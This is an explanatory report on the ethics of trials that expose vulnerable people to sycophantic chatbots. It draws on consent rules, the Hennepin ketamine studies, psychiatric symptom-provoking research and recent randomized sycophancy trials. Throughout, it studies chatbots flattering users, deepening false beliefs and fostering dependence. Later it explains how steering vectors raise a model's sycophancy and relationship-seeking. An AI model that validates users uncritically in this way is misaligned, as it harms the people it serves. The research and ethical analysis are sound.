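Once a study is above minimal risk, the Common Rule requires the board to decide whether the risks are "reasonable in relation to" any benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge, but it gives no formula for doing so. People in the agreeable arm would probably gain nothing from having their suspicions validated for a month, so the case for approval would depend almost entirely on the importance of the knowledge. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research, requires that the importance of a study's objective outweigh the risks and burdens to participants.

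A risky trial helps people only if it gives a clear answer and a company or regulator acts on that answer. A simple count of people helped and harmed ignores this condition, so it could make almost any such trial look worthwhile. Even a tiny reduction in risk across all of ChatGPT's users could spare thousands of people, against perhaps two made ill in the trial. However many people might benefit, the board must also be satisfied that the researchers could not learn the same thing at less risk, for example by recruiting less vulnerable people.

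A trial that is too small to answer its question fails this test at any level of risk. If an illness affects fewer than one person in 1,000, the most likely result of a trial with 100 people in each arm is no cases, and participants would have taken the risk without helping to answer the question.

Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board reviewing a sycophancy trial would therefore consider the danger to participants, but not the danger to later users if a company used the results to build a more persuasive chatbot.

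### Choosing participants and protecting them

Fair selection requires distributing a study's risks fairly as well as avoiding favoritism. If researchers recruited mainly through a website that pays people to take part in studies, people who needed the money would bear most of the risk, though all chatbot users would benefit. The Code of Federal Regulations lists economically disadvantaged people among those who may be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, along with children, prisoners and people with impaired decision-making ability.

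When participants are likely to be vulnerable in this way, the study must include "additional safeguards". The Common Rule's companion regulations detail protections for pregnant women, prisoners and children, but not for adults with mental illness, so each board must judge which safeguards are enough. For people at risk of psychosis, a board might require researchers to check that participants understand the study before they enroll, and to keep contact details for a relative or clinician they can call. A board that regularly reviews studies of vulnerable people must also consider adding a member who has worked with them.

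These rules may soon change. The US Department of Health and Human Services says in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* that it is considering revising the Common Rule to expand exemptions for some low-risk research. Gill (2026) reports in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a newsletter post strongly critical of the plan, that the department also wants to redefine "undue influence". The department had not published the proposed text when Gill wrote on September 20, 2026. Broader exemptions could spare more ten-minute chatbot studies from review, but a month-long trial of validating suspicious beliefs would be hard to describe as low-risk. A narrower definition of undue influence could matter more for that trial, because fewer people might be owed additional safeguards.

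### When a board can waive consent

Researchers normally have to tell participants what the study is for, what will happen and what the foreseeable risks are. A board can waive consent or alter what participants learn beforehand only if it finds that:

- the study poses no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration;
- if they use information that identifies people, they could not practicably use anonymous information instead;
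- the change will not harm participants' rights and welfare;
- the researchers will give participants more information afterward, whenever that is appropriate.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed minimal risk among the conditions in its April 2026 summary of the rule. The month-long trial does not meet that condition, so researchers would have to tell participants that the chatbot could make their symptoms worse, even if concealing this would be useful to the study.

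The ten-minute study could meet the first condition, but it might fail the second. According to guidance from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, the test is whether requiring consent would make the research itself impracticable, not whether consent would be hard to get. The research may be impracticable if asking for consent would threaten the validity of the results. That could apply to a flattery study, because people who expect flattery may discount it. This would support hiding one detail from volunteers who have otherwise consented, but not enrolling people without their knowledge, since the researchers are in contact with every participant and can ask them.

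A board should also ask for evidence that researchers need to hide the detail. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, some users who suspected sycophancy still spiraled into false beliefs. If real people respond similarly, researchers could tell participants about the flattery and still observe an effect, though perhaps a weaker one. Even when a board allows an alteration of consent, researchers must still give people the information that "a reasonable person would want" before deciding whether to take part.

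### The Hennepin ketamine studies

An ethics board in Minneapolis let researchers skip consent in studies that were far from minimal risk. *The Hennepin Healthcare Forced Ketamine Studies, Excited Delirium, and Police Violence* (Elliott and Wilson, 2025) describes two studies of ways to sedate agitated people before they reached the hospital. In the first, published in 2016, paramedics from Hennepin Healthcare injected 146 people with either ketamine, an anesthetic that can cause hallucinations, or haloperidol, an antipsychotic. Ketamine sedated people in a median of 5 minutes, compared with 17 for haloperidol. But nearly 40% of those who received ketamine had such serious breathing problems that they needed a tube in their airway, almost ten times the rate with haloperidol.

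None of these people had agreed to take part, and they learned about the study only afterward, when they could ask the researchers to leave out their data. Despite the results, the hospital began a second study in 2017, comparing ketamine with the sedative midazolam. Its subjects included Brittany Buckley, who had been drinking on the anniversary of her father's death when a friend asked the police to check on her. She objected to going to the hospital, but paramedics strapped her to a gurney and injected her with ketamine. She woke a day later with a breathing tube and a form titled "Notification of Enrollment". The hospital suspended the study in June 2018, after the *Minneapolis Star Tribune* reported on it.

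Elliott and Wilson find that the studies broke the rules in three main ways. The researchers relied on a waiver of consent that is available only for minimal-risk research, meaning research no riskier than daily life or a routine exam, although the injection they studied often leads to a breathing tube. The board approved the studies by expedited review, which is also reserved for minimal-risk research, so its full membership never debated them. And according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the board did not establish that the studies had additional safeguards for vulnerable people, although many participants had a history of mental illness or addiction and were often too ill, injured or intoxicated to think clearly. The FDA sent warning letters to two investigators. Three investigations that Hennepin Healthcare paid for cleared the organization of blame.

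The ambulances carried only ketamine for six months and only haloperidol for the other six, so the date determined which drug a person received, whatever the paramedic thought best. The researchers had nonetheless defended the minimal-risk label by calling their work "observational". Chatbot researchers could make the same mistake by describing a comparison of two commercial chatbots as observational because both are already on the market. If the researchers decide who uses which chatbot, they are running an experiment and are responsible for the difference in risk.

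US rules allow some emergency research without consent even when it poses more than minimal risk. Elliott and Wilson explain that participants must be in a life-threatening situation, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study must offer a prospect of direct benefit. The Hennepin researchers did not apply under this exception, and a trial of agreeable chatbots could not qualify.

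Elliott and Wilson also compare trials of this kind with the Declaration of Helsinki, which allows people who cannot consent to take part only if they are likely to benefit personally or if the risk and burden are minimal. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets a similar standard in England and Wales. Research that offers no benefit to adults who lack capacity must seek knowledge about their condition or its care, and the risk to them must be negligible. These standards matter even for a chatbot trial that enrolls only people who can consent, because a participant could become too delusional to understand the study. Researchers could not then justify keeping that person in the agreeable arm by citing their earlier consent.

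For research that carries real risk and isn't meant to treat the participants, Elliott and Wilson suggest a comparison with challenge studies, in which researchers provoke symptoms on purpose. The participants are often healthy, paid volunteers, and the acceptable risk is typically much lower than in a trial that might improve their health. A study in which people spent a month talking to a chatbot that validates their suspicions would effectively be a challenge study that uses conversation instead of a drug.

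## Psychiatric studies that provoked symptoms on purpose

Psychiatrists have for decades run challenge studies, which provoke symptoms on purpose. Some had people with panic disorder inhale carbon dioxide to set off an attack. Others gave people who had recovered from depression a drink that lowers tryptophan, which the body needs to make serotonin, to see whether the depression would briefly return. A few used no drug and instead had participants speak in public or put them in a sad mood. Donald Rosenstein gave these examples in *Psychiatric Symptom Provoking Studies*, addressed to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel that advised the US president, in May 1998. He worked at the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), which runs and funds much of this research. He stressed that researchers want the symptoms to appear, unlike side effects, so that they can observe what changes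 in the brain as the symptoms come and go.

The closest precedents for a trial of agreeable chatbots are the studies that used drugs to produce psychotic symptoms.

### Ketamine in healthy volunteers

The best-known of these studies, *Subanesthetic effects of the noncompetitive NMDA antagonist, ketamine, in humans* (Krystal, Karper and colleagues, 1994), recruited 19 healthy people through advertisements. Ketamine, the anesthetic used in the Hennepin studies, blocks one type of receptor for glutamate, a chemical that brain cells use to signal each other. PCP, a street drug that acts on the same receptor, can give healthy people symptoms that closely resemble those of schizophrenia, so researchers suspected that glutamate plays a part in the illness.

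On each of three days, every volunteer received a 40-minute infusion into a vein. One was a placebo, and the other two contained 0.1 and 0.5 milligrams of ketamine per kilogram of body weight, doses far too small to put anyone to sleep. The study was randomized and double-blind, meaning that neither the volunteers nor the staff were supposed to know which infusion was which. The team scored symptoms of schizophrenia on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, a standard clinical measure, and used other scales for distorted perception and for dissociation, a sense of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings. The volunteers also took tests of attention, memory, verbal fluency and flexible thinking.

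Ketamine produced behavior similar to both the positive symptoms of schizophrenia, such as delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking, and the negative symptoms, such as flat emotion and withdrawal. The volunteers' perception changed and they felt detached. They did worse at staying alert, producing words, sorting cards by a changing rule and recalling words after a delay. But their scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short screening test for dementia, did not change significantly. A quick check that participants were oriented and could answer simple questions would have missed these effects, and it would probably miss a growing delusion too.

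Krystal and colleagues needed only 19 volunteers because each received all three infusions, which let them compare the same person's responses to each one. This design works only if each treatment wears off before the next begins. If an agreeable chatbot made someone surer on Monday that a neighbor was spying on her, she would bring that belief to Thursday's session with a blunter chatbot. A trial of lasting changes in belief therefore needs a separate group for each chatbot, which means exposing more people.

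Many teams have since repeated the experiment. *Association of Ketamine With Psychiatric Symptoms and Implications for Its Therapeutic Use* (Beck, Hindley and colleagues, 2020) pooled 36 studies with 725 healthy participants. Symptoms rose by an average of 18.4 points on one common scale, which is roughly the difference between a mildly ill and a markedly ill patient with schizophrenia. The estimate is on the high side because Beck and colleagues used the highest dose in each study and, where they had a choice, the moment when symptoms peaked.

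Positive symptoms rose about twice as much in studies that began with a rapid dose of ketamine as in those that used only a slow infusion, though only two studies used the slow infusion alone. Beck and colleagues suspect that many volunteers could tell when they had received ketamine, so expectation may explain part of the response. In a chatbot experiment, participants who notice that the chatbot is flattering them could likewise guess which group they are in.

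### Stimulants and ketamine in patients

Studies of healthy volunteers could show that ketamine causes something like psychosis. Researchers wanted to give it to people with schizophrenia to find out how closely its effects resemble the illness. Other teams gave patients a stimulant, either amphetamine or methylphenidate (which Ms. A was taking before both of her episodes). Some of these teams examined whether a patient's reaction predicted a later relapse. Amphetamine was a less complete model of schizophrenia than ketamine because it does not reliably cause negative symptoms.

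*Long-Term Outcome of Patients Who Receive Ketamine during Research* (Lahti, Warfel and colleagues, 2001) describes 30 people with schizophrenia who received ketamine on a research ward in Maryland. Each had up to four doses, usually over two weeks. All received it while taking antipsychotic medication, and six received it again while off medication. Twenty minutes after a medium dose, positive symptoms were 30% higher than after a placebo, but they returned to their starting level by 90 minutes. Anxiety scores did not rise significantly.

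Across 90 ketamine infusions, Lahti and colleagues recorded no serious adverse events. One patient became more paranoid for ten minutes, another grew anxious because she felt numb and light-headed, and both refused further infusions. Two patients reported stronger delusions one to 24 hours after an infusion, and a third reported more visual hallucinations. These symptoms passed within 48 hours without treatment. The team could not establish that ketamine had caused them, because delusions in schizophrenia often get stronger or weaker for no obvious reason. Researchers testing chatbots on vulnerable people would have the same trouble establishing whether the chatbot had made a particular participant worse.

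The patients' reactions also weakened the case for recruiting more patients. In *Effects of Ketamine in Normal and Schizophrenic Volunteers*, the Maryland group found that ketamine raised positive symptoms by similar amounts and over a similar time in patients and healthy people. The symptoms it caused in patients resembled those of their own illness. The group concluded that healthy volunteers could take the place of patients in many such experiments.

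Studying patients was still useful. Haloperidol, an older antipsychotic, did not reverse the psychosis that ketamine caused in them, but another team reported that clozapine blunted it. Lahti and colleagues think this difference may help explain why clozapine works better than other antipsychotics. Including patients in a chatbot trial is harder to justify this way, because researchers would be looking for a harm to prevent and could often look for it in healthier people first.

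Lahti and colleagues then asked whether ketamine had made the illness worse in the long run. They compared 25 of the patients with 25 others who had joined different studies on the same ward. After about eight months, the two groups did not differ significantly in symptoms, in disturbances such as fights with other patients, or in medication. The ketamine group's average symptom score was 4.6 points lower, though given the statistical uncertainty, it could have been up to about one point higher than the comparison group's.

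This is reassuring about the average patient, with some reservations. The ketamine group went home on more antipsychotic medication than the comparison group, equivalent to 17.4 milligrams of haloperidol rather than 14.0. Chance could explain the difference, but the extra medication could also have masked some worsening. The staff who rated symptoms could have known who had received ketamine, although they made the ratings routinely, before anyone planned the comparison. Lahti and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to rule out harm.

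### What a clean safety record can rule out

The largest safety record comes from Yale, where researchers gave ketamine to 450 healthy people between 1989 and 2005. They excluded anyone with a psychotic disorder or a family history of one. Across 833 infusions, nine people (2%) had a total of ten adverse mental events that the researchers attributed to ketamine. All but one of these events ended by the end of the test session, and the other was no longer clinically significant within four days. The researchers saw no lasting effects in anyone.

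A record of no lasting harm does not mean that the risk is zero. Suppose each person has a probability *p* of lasting harm. The chance that *n* people all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a particular value of *p* would make such a clean record less than 5% likely, researchers can reject it with 95% confidence. The largest value they cannot reject is the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

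Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 450 people, the limit is 3/450, so the Yale record is compatible with lasting harm to as many as one person in 150. The true rate may be far lower, but these data cannot show it. Counting 833 infusions instead of 450 people does not justify a tighter limit. Someone who tolerates the first infusion will probably tolerate the second, so repeated infusions provide less evidence about rare vulnerabilities than new volunteers would. The same limitation applies to a chatbot trial that counts thousands of conversations among a few dozen people.

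Small studies can miss much higher rates of harm. If none of the 25 patients in the Maryland follow-up had suffered lasting harm, the true rate could still be about 12% by the same rule. The month-long trial imagined earlier would have 200 vulnerable people talk to an agreeable chatbot. If none of them had a psychotic episode, the risk could still be as high as 1.5%. Even if the true risk were 1%, there would be about a 13% chance of seeing no episodes. To exclude a risk above one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 people and no episodes among them.

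The rule also applies only to people like those in the study and to harms the researchers checked for, so the Yale figures can't be used to estimate the risk to volunteers with a family history of psychosis.

### The dispute of the late 1990s

Psychiatric research was already under suspicion by the time Rosenstein testified. A former participant in a "washout" study, in which researchers take patients off their medication, had died by suicide well after the study ended at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a federal office had investigated. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *An Overview of the Issues* noted that researchers often combined washouts with challenges. In the Maryland follow-up, 22 of the 25 ketamine patients had also gone without medication for a time, as had everyone in the comparison group, so the follow-up could not detect any harm from the withdrawal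 itself.

Rosenstein discussed challenge studies separately from washouts. One commissioner, Alexander Capron, suspected that this allowed him to leave out the worst outcomes. Rosenstein answered that the two methods were different and that much challenge research involved no washout. That is true, but participants face the combined risk of everything a study requires of them. If a chatbot trial asked people to stop seeing a therapist or to stay up late talking, the risks of doing so would count as risks of the trial, even if the researchers were only interested in the chatbot.

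Some critics rejected challenge studies altogether. At an October 1998 session recorded in the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Public Comments*, Leslie Alcorn, a patient advocate who took psychiatric medication himself, called experiments that induce psychosis "evil". He doubted that consent meant much when, by one doctor's estimate, half of people with schizophrenia lack insight into their illness. Two other critics, Adil Shamoo and Vera Hassner Sharav, wanted a moratorium on studies that induced psychosis or withdrew medication. A four-part *Boston Globe* series that autumn reported harm to volunteers.

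Other patients wanted the research to continue. James McNulty, who had bipolar disorder and had once been homeless, objected to the suggestion that people like him could not act out of altruism. He said many of them joined studies knowing that the results would probably not help them. Commissioner Alta Charo asked whether he had ever joined a risky study with no prospect of benefit to himself. He said he had not, but that he would. His testimony is good evidence that some patients value taking part in research, but weaker evidence that they would volunteer to be made ill.

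### The conditions defenders accepted

Rosenstein credited his interest in the subject to Franklin Miller, a bioethicist who served with him on an NIMH ethics board. Miller had been troubled by the idea of someone in a white coat making a sick person feel worse. The two published their appraisal as Miller and Rosenstein (1997), in *Psychiatric symptom-provoking studies*. They did not defend every such study. In his testimony, Rosenstein set out conditions that they had proposed or that he would want a study to meet:

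- The science must be sound enough to yield valuable information.
- Participants must be able to consent, and must understand that researchers expect symptoms and that the study is not meant to help them.
- Researchers should not take stable patients off medication only to provoke symptoms.
- They should exclude people with a strong history of suicide or violence from high-risk studies, unless there are compelling reasons and added protections.
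- The challenge should be strong enough to produce a measurable effect, but no stronger.
- Researchers should observe participants and follow up with them more carefully than ordinary care requires.

Most of these conditions also apply to a chatbot trial. The second is stricter than it may look. Consent forms often tell people that a study "may not" benefit them, which still lets them hope that it will. Rosenstein thought they should hear that benefit isn't the purpose. Someone who joins a chatbot study hoping for companionship or advice could easily misunderstand its purpose.

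The commissioners pressed Rosenstein on what these conditions left out. He had said that symptoms were usually mild and brief, and Eric Cassell replied that ethical rules exist for the times when things go badly. The later Yale record supports both points, since nearly all of the 450 volunteers were fine, but one had symptoms that took up to four days to settle. Cassell's point is more useful to people planning a trial, because they have to decide beforehand who will look after a volunteer who reacts badly.

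David Cox was more worried about poor experiments. He said that hitting a car engine with a hammer will stop it but explains little about how the engine works. A trial in which a chatbot praised every idea, claimed to be conscious and urged the user to trust nobody else might well disturb people, but a company couldn't learn from it which of those behaviors to change.

Capron asked whether researchers routinely checked on participants in later years, since a lack of reported harm means little if nobody looked for it. Rosenstein did not think so. He knew of one study that followed healthy volunteers for a year after carbon dioxide had given them panic attacks, and none had another attack. Lahti and colleagues published their eight-month follow-up three years after this exchange. Chatbot researchers have no reason to wait for critics to ask for follow-up, because contacting participants again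 takes little effort compared with running a trial.

### Risk without benefit

None of these conditions fully answers the objection that patients bore the risk while other people stood to gain. Charo distinguished accepting a chance of harm, as happens in most research, from setting out to cause it. An oncologist testing a new drug hopes to avoid side effects, whereas a psychiatrist giving ketamine to a patient with schizophrenia hopes to induce psychosis.

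Rosenstein replied that patients often received something in return. A patient might accept a few unpleasant hours with no benefit as part of a larger research program that also offered treatment. He thought this exchange was acceptable if everyone was open about it. Cassell pointed out that patients agree to such requests because they trust their doctors, and that this trust increases the doctor's duty to protect them. Patients are also less free to refuse than the exchange suggests. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission observed that people who cannot get mental health care elsewhere may see a study as a rare chance of treatment.

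Given this objection, researchers need a reason to choose patients when healthier people could answer the question. It does not follow that research without benefit to participants is always wrong. The healthy volunteers at Yale gained nothing medically either, and few people would say that a well-informed adult may never accept a small risk to help others.

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission came to much the same view in its final recommendations, presented in January 1999. It said ethics boards should not approve research aimed at people with mental disorders when other participants would do, and should give "heightened scrutiny" to studies designed to provoke symptoms. People able to consent could still join a study that carried more than minimal risk and offered them no medical benefit. For those unable to consent, the commission wanted further safeguards, in many cases including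 approval by a new national panel. The panel was never to approve a study that "reasonable, competent persons would decline to enter". Ethics boards could usefully apply the same test to any chatbot trial, including one whose participants can all consent.

To find out how researchers behaved in practice, the commission had asked for the plans and consent forms of nearly 60 recent studies that involved a washout, a placebo or provoked symptoms. Researchers sent only 13 sets. Among these, the commission noticed potentially coercive recruitment, consent forms that left out risks, and risks wrongly described as minimal. It drew no general conclusions from so few replies, and asked for an independent review of the whole field.

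According to the Boston Globe's *US Agency Curbs Psychosis Tests, Reviews Funding* (1999), the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) suspended the ketamine studies at its own campus after a review found that they lacked scientific merit. Officials denied that the studies had harmed anyone. The institute's director, Steven Hyman, also won approval for a panel of advisers, outside ethicists, and patients or their relatives to review proposed studies that would provoke symptoms or withdraw medication. He feared that research would not survive if the public lost trust in it.

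That workgroup soon had to address much more than provoked symptoms, including how to explain random assignment and whether doctors should recruit their own patients. After two years, its chair and her colleagues concluded that researchers had very little evidence to guide them on such questions. Local ethics boards had little more guidance. *IRB review of psychiatric medication discontinuation and symptom-provoking studies* (1999) noted that boards did not even have an agreed definition of the "mentally disabled" people they had to protect under federal rules.

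The federal government adopted few of the commission's ideas outright. In its *Analysis and Proposed Actions Regarding the NBAC Report* (2001), a working group at the US health department agreed in principle that studies provoking symptoms deserve closer scrutiny. The group doubted that the national panel could review all the studies it would receive, and left the decision about independent review to the director of the National Institutes of Health. A board reviewing a chatbot trial today can still use the commission's reasoning.

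### How a chatbot differs from a drug

Ketamine wears off fairly predictably. In data from three North American research centers that Lahti and colleagues cite, its effects on patients' symptoms usually lasted less than an hour and never more than two. Nobody can similarly predict how long a belief will last. A participant may forget by dinner what a chatbot told her about her neighbor, or she may start watching his windows and find what looks like confirmation.

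People who receive a drug have an explanation for what they feel. Rosenstein met panic patients who were reassured when an infusion of lactate set off an attack and one of salt water did not, because this suggested a physical cause. A participant persuaded by a chatbot may have no such explanation. She remembers the arguments, and they may still seem good to her after the researchers tell her where they came from.

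The setting also differs. A volunteer receiving an infusion with a nurse beside him is unlikely to resign from his job or confront his wife during the worst 20 minutes, but someone using a chatbot at home can do either at any time. Researchers could make a chatbot trial safer by holding every session in a laboratory and keeping participants there until they felt settled. However, they would learn less about people who talk to a chatbot alone for many nights, and a participant could still act on a belief after going home.

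Drug researchers also know how much they have given. Responses to ketamine varied widely, but any laboratory can give the same 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. With a chatbot, the dose depends partly on what the participant brings up. Two people assigned to the same agreeable model may have very different experiences if one asks about recipes and the other asks about messages hidden in license plates.

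In other ways a chatbot is easier to control. The Maryland researchers injected each dose over 60 seconds and then could only wait for the body to clear it, whereas a chatbot researcher can end a conversation mid-sentence. The Maryland team rated symptoms before the injection and then at 20, 90 and 180 minutes, but a transcript records everything the participant and the chatbot wrote. If someone begins to describe a plot, researchers can find the message where it first appeared and see how the chatbot answered.

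These advantages depend on a person or reliable software checking the conversation in time to act, because a participant who stops sleeping may need help days before researchers would otherwise read the transcript. Even after the conversation ends, the participant still holds the belief and can keep discussing it with another chatbot, where the researchers can't see it.

The greatest weakness of the comparison is that neither the Yale nor the Maryland record covers people who are vulnerable to psychosis but have never had an episode, for whom an agreeable chatbot may be most dangerous. The Yale volunteers had no personal or family history of psychosis. Most of the Maryland patients had lived with schizophrenia for years, and the ward generally did not admit people early in their illness. Rosenstein said that the 750th panic attack is less distressing than the first, and thought that familiarity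 made provoked symptoms easier to bear.

For them, a bad outcome would be a first psychotic episode. Another witness at the 1998 hearing, Dr. Shore, told the commission that the longer people with schizophrenia are psychotic before they first get adequate treatment, the worse they do in the long term. A chatbot participant who becomes psychotic at home might go untreated for weeks, whereas a ketamine volunteer is already in the care of doctors.

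## Trials that have already varied chatbot behavior, and how to set the dose

Researchers have randomly assigned thousands of people to more agreeable or less agreeable chatbots, though without trying to provoke delusions. Participants mostly talked about quarrels, politics or everyday problems, and the researchers measured changes in their opinions and feelings. These trials show that an agreeable chatbot can shift ordinary people's judgment within minutes. They also show how much the result depends on the dose (how agreeable the chatbot is and how much people talk to it) and on what the researchers compare it with.

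### Single conversations

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants. A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues describes two such experiments in detail. In one, 804 people read about a dilemma in which an online forum had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read a chatbot's reply, which either endorsed the narrator's behavior or sided with the forum, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the other, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own past.

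People who read the endorsing reply rated themselves about 2 points more in the right on a 7-point scale, and about 1.5 points less willing to make amends. In the live conversations, which are the better guide to ordinary use, the differences were about 1 point and half a point. Participants knew their own quarrels far better than the invented ones, which may have made it harder for the chatbot to persuade them.

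The team asked participants for relatively low-stakes conflicts, partly to limit distress. They also tuned the sycophantic chatbot to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Participants in that arm therefore got roughly the level of endorsement they could have got from a commercial chatbot, while the blunter chatbot differed more from what is commercially available.

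*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their attitudes, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbot also made people more likely to think they were better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased.

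Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A future trial could separate the two effects by including a chatbot that is warm and validating but presents evidence on both sides. If beliefs hardened less with that chatbot, companies could reduce the danger without making their products colder.

Researchers can study how a false belief grows even when the belief is about something trivial. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people played a short game in which a chatbot showed them the numbers 2-4-6 and they guessed the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from then seeing 8-10-12, because it fits both her guess and the true rule, but it feels like confirmation.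 Seeing 2-8-14 would have shown her that her guess was wrong.

After three rounds, 29.5% of people who saw random even numbers had found the rule, compared with 8.4% when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm each guess and 5.9% when they gave GPT-5.1 no special instructions about which numbers to show. Without those instructions, GPT-5.1 also inflated people's confidence about as much as an openly sycophantic chatbot.

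Batista and Griffiths give a mathematical explanation. Suppose a user considers several rules, with probability p(h) for each rule h. She states one of them, chosen in proportion to those probabilities, and the chatbot shows her an example drawn from the rule she stated. She updates her beliefs as though the example, d, came from the real world. Averaged over the guesses she might state and the examples she might see,

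E[p(h | d)] = p(h).

On average, such users' beliefs get no closer to the truth, but each user becomes more confident in her guess because the chatbot keeps giving her examples that fit it.

The game took a median of 5.4 minutes, and a mistaken belief about even numbers is unlikely to lead anyone to a serious decision such as quitting a job. That makes the game a good way to test a chatbot before a riskier trial. But it is a poor model of a delusion because participants have no stake in the answer, whereas Ms. A badly wanted her brother to have left something for her to find.

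### Weeks of conversations

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. They assigned participants to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 sessions of 7 to 20 turns each, and the chatbot kept no memory between sessions. Participants chose from 16 topics that the team had designed so that uncritical validation could do real harm. The topics included thinking of ending a friendship, neglecting sleep, and relying on unhealthy habits to cope.

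Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. They were also nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. The team found no effect on intellectual humility, and emotional well-being did not differ between the chatbots.

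The trial produced only small average changes, even though its topics were riskier. That is somewhat reassuring about ordinary adults who have a dozen short conversations with a chatbot that doesn't remember the earlier ones, but it is less informative about someone who talks all night to a chatbot that remembers the previous night.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI, assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal ones or anything they liked. They did not vary the chatbot's agreeableness. Participants had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

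People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Participants chose how long to talk, though, so this result, like a survey's, can't show that longer use caused the difference. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the season or the holidays could explain the drop.

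Changing one trait of a chatbot can also change another. The researchers in this trial varied how the chatbot communicated, but the amount of validation changed too. The text version validated users' feelings in about 15% of its messages, compared with 11% for the engaging voice and 9% for the neutral voice.

### How a steering vector sets the dose

Most of these teams controlled the chatbot with a system prompt, a hidden set of instructions about how to behave. Prompts are easy to write but control the dose only roughly. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, wrote prompts for a "soft" and a "hard" sycophant, and both versions validated users in 94% of replies on a standard test. But when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the soft version still gave the right answer 45% of the time and the hard version only 9%. A trial that measured dose by validation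 alone would have missed this difference.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a more precise method. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer as the model runs:

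steered activations = original activations + (λ × steering vector)

The multiplier λ sets the strength. At 0 the model behaves normally, a positive value strengthens the chosen trait, and a negative value reverses it.

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary how much a chatbot seeks a relationship with its user, for example by showing emotion, claiming to have had experiences, or expressing personal interest in the user. They used language models to generate thousands of pairs of replies, with one relationship-seeking and one distant reply in each pair. They then adjusted a vector until adding it to a model's internal activations made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download.

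Before the main trial, the researchers had 297 people rate conversations at different steering strengths (λ). The chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its writing stayed about as coherent. The researchers also simulated users who tried to talk the model out of its assigned style, for example by asking it to act more like a tool. Prompted models shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, but the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point when tested at a λ of 1.5 in either direction, stronger than anything in the main trial. This resistance would matter in a long trial of sycophancy, because a participant who tells a blunt chatbot to stop arguing could otherwise effectively switch to the sycophantic arm without the researchers noticing.

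In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team assigned about 400 people to each of five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. They also randomized whether people discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 had only one session, and most answered questions again about a month later.

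Participants found the relationship-seeking chatbots more engaging than the distant ones, by 11 points out of 100 in the first session but 4 points by the twentieth. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with relationship-seeking chatbots were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a moderate dose of about +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because people found the strongest version excessive.

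The team also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same trait. The typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, so the dose with the largest effect was only moderately above what people already use.

Kirk and colleagues looked for dependence in individuals by tracking how much each person liked the chatbot and how sad they were to part from it. They classified a person as showing signs of dependency if sadness rose over the month while liking fell. About 23% of participants fitted this pattern. It was roughly 4.3 percentage points more common with relationship-seeking chatbots than with distant ones, or one additional person for every 23 exposed (1 ÷ 0.043 ≈ 23). The difference was one additional person for every 11 exposed when they compared emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot to political conversations with a distant one.

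"One in 23" describes a tendency, and these people were not necessarily addicted. The classification depends on whether each measure rose or fell, so a small change counts. Sadness also rose mainly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. The comparison between arms is still fair, because every arm ended in the same way.

The vector changed sycophancy as well as relationship-seeking. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a λ of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Participants who received a warmer chatbot also received a more agreeable one, so the trial cannot establish which trait made them attached. To study sycophancy alone, researchers could train a vector on pairs of replies that are equally warm but differ in whether they agree with the user. They would then need to check that warmth stayed constant as agreement rose.

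### Safeguards, and what the trials did not measure

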